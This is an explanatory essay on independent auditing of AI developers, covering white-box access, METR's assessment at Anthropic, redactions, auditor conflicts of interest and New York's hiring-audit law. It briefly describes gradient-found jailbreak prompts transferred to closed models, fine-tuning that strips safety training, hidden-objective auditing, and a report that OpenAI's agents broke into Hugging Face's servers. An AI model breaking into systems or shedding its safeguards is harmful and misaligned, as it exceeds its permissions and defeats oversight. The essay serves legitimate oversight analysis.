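White-box access makes that search easier. With the weights, an auditor can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each part of the input would affect the output. A program can use this to improve an attack step by step instead of guessing. The prompts it finds often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. A black-box auditor can use this method too, but it finds only weaknesses that the two models share.

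An auditor who can fine-tune a model can also test what it would do if somebody removed its safety training. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still have the knowledge to fulfil them, and researchers have almost entirely undone safety training by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. Such a test shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, which is hard to learn from the model's refusals.

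Casper and colleagues also hope that white-box access will help auditors show that a fault is absent. Their example is a model that might pander to users' political views. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. An auditor with access to the activations could try to train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do so, the model would have nothing to base its pandering on. In practice, a classifier might fail only because it is a poor one, even though the activations contain the information. A successful classifier would not prove that the model panders either, since the activations may encode a user's politics without affecting the model's answers.

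The evidence on whether white-box access helps in practice is mixed. In the hidden-objective experiment, only the team without access to the weights and training data failed. But the auditing agents in *AuditBench* did best with tools that didn't require access to the model's internals.

### Data, records and computing logs

An auditor who has a model's training data can check whether it includes the test questions. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 80 percent. The auditor searches the training data and finds 100 of the questions there, with their answers. The model answered 98 of those correctly but only 62 of the other 100. The 62 percent is a better estimate of how it would do on new questions, and nobody could have calculated it from the model's answers alone.

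Auditors who can see internal records can check whether a company's claims match its own evidence. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about the use of its models, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and question wording. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on later evidence, including its own tests.

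Computing logs can help an auditor check whether a company has trained a model that it did not mention. A hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its logs show 45 million for training known models, 15 million for serving customers and 3 million of idle time, which leaves 9 million unexplained. If the auditor is worried about training runs of 5 million chip-hours or more, the unexplained hours are enough for one.

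Brundage and colleagues point out that such a gap may also mean the company has lost track of its own activities. But a log with no gap proves little if the company can label a secret training run as customer traffic. To rule that out, an auditor needs a way to check the logs against what the chips did, which is technically difficult.

### Why auditors need people

Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko, "These auditors need access to people, primarily." He said an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. Reading a million documents at two minutes each would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. A language model can search them much faster, but the auditor still has to know what to ask for, and an employee may be able to name the few that matter.

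Interviews can also reveal whether staff follow the written rules, as the interviews with the bank's loan officers did, but employees can be wrong about their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR, which was studying the company at the time, treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish. Chiodo is probably right that people are the best guide to what an auditor should examine, but the auditor should then check what they say against the records.

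### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues based their four AI Assurance Levels on these differences in access. Each level specifies how long an audit should take and what the auditor should see, which limits what they can conclude.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several versions of one system through an online interface, plus a few internal documents, over weeks or a few months | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
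| 2: moderate | Some model internals, samples of training data and logs, computing records, decision records and staff from several departments, over months | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving it | The company's tests gave the results it reported, and it followed its own rules for this release |
| 3: high | All models' weights, the training data, and any process or decision it wants to examine, over several years | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
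| 4: very high | Everything in level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, the chips themselves and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has found a way to cheat that the designers of the checks did not know about | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried hard to evade them |

At the first level, an auditor can still find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or an obvious conflict between a company's policy and its documents. But the auditor can't detect deliberate concealment and learns little about the rest of the company. At the second level, the auditor can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, and can check that the model it tested is the one customers are using.

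METR's work before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 resembles the first level. According to METR (2026), Anthropic provided ten business days of access through an online interface, with the model's reasoning visible. It also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few tests itself but relied mainly on the information from Anthropic. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI filled in for GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, which is reasonable only if the answers were true.

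Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, as the minimum for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon. In January 2026, they expected this to be feasible by mid-year if companies and auditors standardised their methods and agreed on how to protect trade secrets. They estimate, very roughly, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

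Money alone would not make the top two levels possible. For the third, auditors need detailed logs and computing records with cryptographic proof of their origin, such as proof that a particular training run produced a particular model. They also need software that detects when a company changes a model, and better methods for interpreting a model's internals. Some of the gaps are institutional, such as the lack of accredited auditors, an oversight body that can read their unredacted reports, and a way to pay them that doesn't rely on the company under audit.

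The fourth level assumes the company may be cheating, so auditors could not even trust the chips' reports of what they had run. They would need reliable hardware checks and might have to destroy some chips to look for tampering. Governments would probably have to take part. Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon, and even then they were unsure.

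### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. An evaluator could not have determined this by testing a released model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and employees' use of AI.

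Brinsa reports that the data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models and the date when most employees could first use each model. Employees can use a model to help build its successor long before the model is released, so an outsider who relies on release dates gets the wrong timeline.

METR's reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one.
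2. It compared the growth of this index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9, one year contains nearly two years of progress at the old rate.
3. It repeated the calculation under other assumptions and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, a year would contain only about 13 months of progress at the old rate, which is hardly an acceleration.
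4. It weighed these figures against the interviews and other internal evidence.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

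Access also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. According to Brinsa, the public version of the company's August risk report said that AI had sped up research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up and said that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but said that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

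The assessment involved more time, interviews and internal data than a typical first-level audit, but it didn't meet all the requirements of the second level. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and wasn't given the chance. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the assessment about the pace of research, but not whether the resources Anthropic devotes to safety are keeping up.

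### What the public did not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment. METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The published benchmark estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9, but readers can't see much of the evidence that led METR to settle on about 2. METR acknowledges that they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

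The agreement did let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether METR's findings depended on them. Otherwise, readers might have assumed they were seeing all the important evidence. Redactions affect some reports more than others. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several companies, METR could state that it knew of no important redacted evidence beyond what the report mentioned. But METR admits that it set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, partly to preserve its working relationships with the companies.

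Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's policy on scaling up its models safely, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and also called the details commercially sensitive. Both reasons may be sincere. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing details that speed it up would be reckless, but the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. An outsider can't tell which reason was behind a particular redaction.

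Critics had predicted this. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators much deeper access while reserving the company's right to redact sensitive or proprietary information. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety." Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one."

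Amodei had also promised that Anthropic could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. METR's published work includes the estimate of 2 and the criticism of the August report, which is some evidence that the company kept this promise. But the promise does not cover the evidence behind the findings, and sceptics can more easily dismiss a conclusion if nobody can check it.

### Why companies hold back

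Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues also point to legal obstacles, including privacy law and export controls that restrict what foreign nationals may see. Developers who share an auditor may also worry that one company's secrets will reach another.

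Attackers can target evaluators too. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake, but failed. METR believes neither group saw anything sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses. An evaluator that held the weights of an unreleased model would be a much more attractive target.

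Casper and colleagues think the risk from auditors is manageable. They suggest that a developer's own employees may be more likely to pass on know-how, because AI companies regularly hire from one another. The comparison is fair, but each auditor adds to the risk that employees already pose.

### Ways to protect secrets

An auditor can study a model's internals without receiving a copy of it. Casper and colleagues propose an interface through which the auditor submits an analysis, and the company's servers run it on the real model and return only the results. The auditor could develop the analysis on a mock version first. The hard part is deciding which results are safe to return. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies 4,096 input numbers by a table of weights. An auditor who could record the exact inputs and results for 4,096 suitably different cases could solve for the whole table.

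Engineers can also run a test inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the hardware, so that the company cannot see the test questions and the auditor cannot copy the model. Keeping the questions secret stops the company from training its next model to pass the test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but Brundage and colleagues say the trials involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

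A simpler solution is for auditors to read sensitive material at the company's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Anthropic began giving METR similar access in October, when it provided six METR employees with workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

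Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean team" from company mergers. Before a merger, a few people may read the other firm's confidential files, but they take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. In an AI audit, a small group could examine the most sensitive records under a strict non-disclosure agreement and give their colleagues only the conclusions. Different groups could also see different parts of the records, so that no single leak would reveal everything. But an auditor who sees only one part may miss a problem that only a comparison of parts would reveal.

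METR already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, according to a February description of its safeguards (METR, 2026). Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. METR also warns them against confirming that they don't have access to a particular model, because a listener could use a few such answers to work out which one they do have.

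These precautions make it safer for a company to show its evidence to an auditor, but they don't let the public see any more of it. METR had already seen everything that Anthropic redacted from the November assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a second auditor with the same access repeat the key steps, and sending disputes over redactions to arbitration. Readers would still have to take the evidence on trust, but two organisations would vouch for it instead of one. The same paper recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors may do.

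Journalists, academics and campaign groups usually have no agreement with the company. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) reports a complaint by the researcher Deb Raji that some companies have used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop them from collecting data. Raji proposed that a regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission, which already has powers to obtain information from companies, should pass data on to qualified outside auditors, who could then examine a system without its owner's permission.

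## Why independence matters and what weakens it

Readers of METR's November assessment had to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Whether they should trust it depends partly on how skilled METR's staff are and partly on whether the staff had any reason to please Anthropic.

### The argument for outside auditors

The usual argument for independence is that somebody with no stake in the outcome should examine the evidence and report on it, because developers gain from favourable results and the public can't see the evidence behind them, some of which has to stay confidential. Brundage and colleagues make a similar argument, and add that companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work.

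The first premise can hold even though a disaster would hurt the developer too, because the developer would bear only part of the cost. Suppose a flaw has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, of which the developer would pay $200 million. Fixing it would delay the release and cost $5 million. The developer's expected loss from the flaw is only $2 million, so it saves money by releasing the model without the fix. But the expected loss to everyone, including the developer, is $10 million, so it should fix the flaw first. The developer can make this choice without lying, but it also has a reason to give itself the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear.

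Alarming test results can also benefit a developer by making its model look powerful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype when it talks about risks. An outside examiner should therefore check for exaggerated claims of danger as well as of safety.

Outsiders can gather only some of the evidence themselves. Anyone can test a public chatbot for bias, and Latanya Sweeney didn't need Google's permission to study its advertisements. But outsiders can't see how a developer uses an unreleased model, or which results it left out of a report. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's admission that, although Anthropic's published reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

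Some details really would help attackers, but companies can abuse the third premise by calling something confidential because it is embarrassing. Confidentiality can also hinder the science. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies a more developed science than exists. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. A financial auditor can apply known rules to secret figures, but when the rules themselves are in doubt, other researchers need to see the evidence, not just an auditor's private verdict, to improve them.

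Even if all three premises hold, the examiner need not be a private firm. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine high-risk settings, including aviation safety and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors would do most black-box tests, and audits of governance and security, under public oversight. The study describes who does the auditing in each industry but does not measure which arrangement works best.

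### Four objections

The first objection is that every auditor is another way for secrets to get out. METR's two security incidents show that attackers do try. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that evaluators who work inside the developer's systems can have deeper access under stronger security controls. That makes leaks less likely, but it brings the evaluators closer to the people they are judging.

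Cost is a weaker objection for frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is tiny next to the cost of developing a frontier model, although a delayed release could cost far more than the fee. The same fee could ruin a small company that sells hiring software to a dozen clients. A sensible rule would require less of that company or let its clients share one audit.

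Insiders also know the system better. The engineer who trained a model may remember which shortcut the team took, while an outsider might need weeks to find it. This is a good reason to keep internal testing and to let auditors interview engineers, but the engineers still have a stake in the release, so someone else should make the final judgment.

The most serious objection is that audits may reassure people falsely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Suppose 20 out of 100 systems have a serious fault, and an auditor who is eager to please passes all 80 sound systems and 18 of the faulty ones. Of the 98 systems that pass, 18 percent are faulty, so the audit has barely reduced a buyer's risk from the original 20 percent. If buyers believe the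 auditor catches 18 of the 20 faulty systems, they will put the risk at 2 in 82, or about 2 percent. They may then stop doing their own checks, which would leave them worse off than with no audit.

### When the client chooses and pays

In most private audits, the client picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Stein and colleagues describe auditors chosen this way as potentially "lenient for re-selection". If a public body chooses the auditor instead, the auditor has a reason to do good work so that it will be chosen again.

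Put crudely, an auditor makes money by softening a finding when:

extra chance of losing the client × future fees > chance of being caught × cost of being caught

Suppose a client is worth $2 million in future fees, and a harsh but honest report makes it 30 percentage points more likely to leave. The report then costs the auditor $600,000 on average. If a softened report has a 2 percent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost $10 million, softening it costs only $200,000 on average. Honesty is cheaper only if the chance of exposure exceeds 6 percent. Most auditors care about more than money, and few face a choice this stark. More often, they have a doubtful result and must decide whether to spend another week on it, knowing that the client would prefer they didn't.

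A company can also get a lenient report from honest auditors. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 20 percent chance of missing a certain fault, and the company asks each for a quick preliminary review. If any of them misses the fault, the company can hire that one, and the public will see only its clean report. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent.

An evaluator that takes no fees may still need other things from the company it evaluates. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and model evaluations. Companies do give it access and tokens (credit for running their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Tokens used for an evaluator's other work, rather than for the test itself, are closer to a gift. METR also raises money from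 donors. In a progress report, METR (2025) said that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

Dependence on access is probably more important. In METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI this spring, the companies had no right to approve the public report. But until they approved the release of their information, any company could have withdrawn without METR telling anyone. METR also writes that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions, and few auditors are this frank about their compromises. Still, one reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

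### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in India. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state of Gujarat required yearly audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and sent the results to the state regulator. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity.

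The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They picked about half of them at random and left the rest under the old system. For the chosen plants, they changed four things:

1. They assigned auditors at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool. They fixed the fee in advance and made it high enough to cover proper measurements, which the usual fees often did not.
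3. They sent engineers back to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for readings that were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particles in the air. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, which accurate readings would not be expected to do.

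Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful at the plants with the new rules, so choosing more honest people can't explain the improvement.

The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical variation in the readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. If the regulator had ignored the reports, more accurate readings might not have reduced pollution.

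The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how well any one of them would work alone. Random assignment without the repeat measurements might have achieved much less. The higher fee may also have helped, since auditors could now afford to take the measurements.

### How far Gujarat resembles AI

The design would transfer most easily to hiring software, because there are many employers and vendors, and a second auditor could recalculate the main results, selection rates and impact ratios, from the same records. A regulator could assign the auditors, collect the fees and recheck one audit in ten using existing methods.

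Random assignment would be harder for frontier models. There are only a handful of leading developers and not many more evaluators who could audit them. If five firms could do an audit and three of them had recently worked for the developer, the random draw would be between the other two. Gujarat's plants also had to be audited, whereas a frontier developer that volunteers for an audit can turn away an assigned auditor it doesn't like.

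Rechecking would only partly work. A second team could run the same tests on the same version of a model to check whether the first reported its results truthfully. But there is no agreed limit on deception in a model, as there was a legal limit for each pollutant in Gujarat. Two honest teams could get the same result and disagree about whether it was worrying, or whether the test was any good.

The biggest difference is that Gujarat's auditors could have got the right answer all along. They needed equipment, a fair fee and a reason to tell the truth. An auditor looking for a hidden objective may have all of these and still miss it. With better incentives, that auditor would report uncertainty more honestly but would still need a method that works.

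### Enron and its auditor

In Gujarat, the auditors worked for small fees. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had more to lose. It audited Enron, an American energy company that hid debts and inflated its profits, partly through partnerships run by its finance chief. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The Powers report (2002), an investigation by a committee of Enron's board, found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on some of the transactions that later brought Enron down. Its auditors were therefore checking arrangements their own firm had helped design.

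When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

Enron's fees were less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have afforded to lose the client. But Enron mattered a great deal to Andersen's Houston office and to the partner in charge of the account. Anyone judging an auditor's independence should therefore ask how much the client matters to the people doing the work, not just to the firm. The case also shows that a famous name is not enough protection, because Andersen's staff approved the accounts even though this put the whole business at risk.

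### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei proposed moving auditors much closer to the companies they audit. Every frontier developer would give a team of "embedded" evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately. Krywko reports that the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings, subject to redactions.

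Six METR staff started work at Anthropic in October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

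The main advantage of embedding evaluators is that they can see decisions as the company makes them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators can watch models develop during training and talk directly to the staff. An evaluator who arrives two weeks before a release sees mostly what the company has prepared. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns.

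The obvious danger is that evaluators will befriend the company's staff. The auditor Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Both also object to the company's right to redact, which could weaken a report even if the evaluators had not grown close to the staff.

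Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a hostile but detailed critique, that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, while Anthropic could simply end METR's access. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

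Gyges's claims about money are less secure. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, which got money from a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but admits to having no proof that the foundation meant the money for METR. The points about staffing and legal power don't depend on the funding claims and are harder to answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes writing embedded evaluators into law, which could stop a company from removing evaluators it dislikes.

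METR's record at Anthropic so far suggests that an embedded evaluator can still criticise its host. On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR published its view that the company's August report had understated how much AI was speeding up research. But friendships take longer than three weeks to build, and a team that wants to return next year may hold back without anyone noticing. An evaluator could limit these risks by rotating its staff and having colleagues who have never worked at the company review each draft.

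Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, Accenture, has a more ordinary conflict of interest. When Anthropic named the consultancy on 18 September, it was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Neither exists yet.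 A month later, Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture may meet that standard as a firm. Its annual revenue is roughly $70 billion, so even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of that revenue. But Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, could come to depend on the contract as Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron. Accenture also uses Claude in its own work, and a damning report could be awkward for both companies.

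### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator relies on employees who are willing to talk. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October and cited reports that some of the information may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

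A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the researchers had done.

The researchers give a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in their own posts. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Korbak said "talking to METR" was his job. The letter says that Balesni, who worked with other companies on ensuring AI systems can still be monitored, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes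 the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Without the messages and the policies, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to discipline staff who leak secrets, even to a respected evaluator, and Korbak's permission to talk to METR may not have covered everything he told it. But the dismissals could do damage even if OpenAI was entirely justified. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide that it is safest to answer an evaluator's questions briefly. The researchers say they fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has already discouraged open disagreement.

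A contract between the company and the evaluator could reduce this risk. It could state what employees may share, protect anyone who follows those rules, and refer disputed cases to someone outside the chain of command. Evaluators could then tell whether an employee who stays silent has nothing to add or is afraid of losing their job.

### Comparing the remedies

Reformers mostly propose five remedies for conflicts of interest. Each deals with a different part of the problem.

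| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The client cannot withhold the auditor's fee | The client may still choose the auditor |
| Assignment by a third body | The client cannot shop for a lenient auditor | The client still controls access |
| Disclosure of fees | The auditor cannot hide the conflict | The conflict itself |
| Cooling-off periods | Staff cannot move straight from auditing a company to working for it, or the reverse | Friendships, and hopes of a job later on |
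| Ban on auditing one's own advice | The auditor does not have to criticise its own work | Dependence on the audit fee |

Pooled funding works best when auditors are also assigned to companies. If companies paid into a fund but still picked their own auditors, the most lenient firm would win the most work and collect the most from the fund. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed rules that would require the largest developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, with a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping". But a fee paid by the developer to the evaluator is itself a financial tie, which pooled funding would remove.

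If a board controlled by the industry runs the pool, it could cut the budget of an auditor who embarrassed its members. A government running the pool could do the same to an auditor who embarrassed a favoured company. Setting the budget several years ahead would make either kind of pressure harder to apply.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to start now, and Brundage and colleagues want it to be mandatory, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, and the people guessing did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure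 may make advisers feel free to exaggerate. Published fees are still useful to regulators and journalists, who can look for patterns across many audits, but they don't protect an individual reader very well.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between AI developers and auditors, in either direction. Someone who built a model last month shouldn't audit it this month, and an auditor shouldn't be negotiating for a job with the client while writing the report. The drawback is serious in a field with so few experts, because a two-year wait could keep an engineer away from auditing until much of their knowledge was out of date. A narrower rule could bar people only from auditing their former employer and let them audit its competitors immediately, provided they can keep the former employer's secrets.

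A ban on auditing one's own advice would have stopped Andersen from reviewing transactions it had helped to design. Under such a ban, the imaginary bank's auditor could still tell the bank that the broker's notes were causing the problem, but it couldn't take a second contract to rebuild the assistant and then certify the result. The same rule would apply to evaluators that sell safety tools. Apollo Research, for instance, offers a monitoring product called Watcher, so someone else would have to assess its customers' monitoring.

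None of the five makes a lenient report more likely to be caught. That would require a second team to repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The auditor should not know in advance which results the second team will check.

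## What audits have changed so far

Repeating an auditor's tests can show whether the report was honest, but not whether the company acted on it. A company can ignore a report even if the auditor had all the access and independence it needed.

The evidence comes mainly from two sources. The first is a New York City law, enforced since 2023, that requires audits of hiring software. Several research teams and a state auditor have examined the results. The second is a count of AI developers' responses to outside findings, which researchers at Harvard published in November 2026. Neither is an experiment like the one in Gujarat, so they can show what happened after audits but can't reliably show whether the audits caused it.

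### What New York City's law requires

Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing on 5 July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). It covers automated tools that help employers choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion. As the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains, an employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if:

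- somebody has audited it for bias within the past year;
- information about the audit is publicly available;
- candidates or employees have received certain notices.

The auditor must be independent and must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If a tool selects people to advance, the auditor compares the share of each demographic group that was selected. If it gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

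The median can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women take an online assessment, and half of each group scores above the median. The published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 100 people with the highest scores, and 70 of them are men, women get interviews at 0.43 times the men's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the audits for relying on measures that don't reflect how employers use the tools.

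They also show that missing data could change many of the results. For example, a tool might select 120 of 400 men and 108 of 400 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If 100 of them were men and 100 were women, and the tool selected 40 of those men and 10 of those women, the true ratio would be 0.74, but the published audit would still show 0.9.

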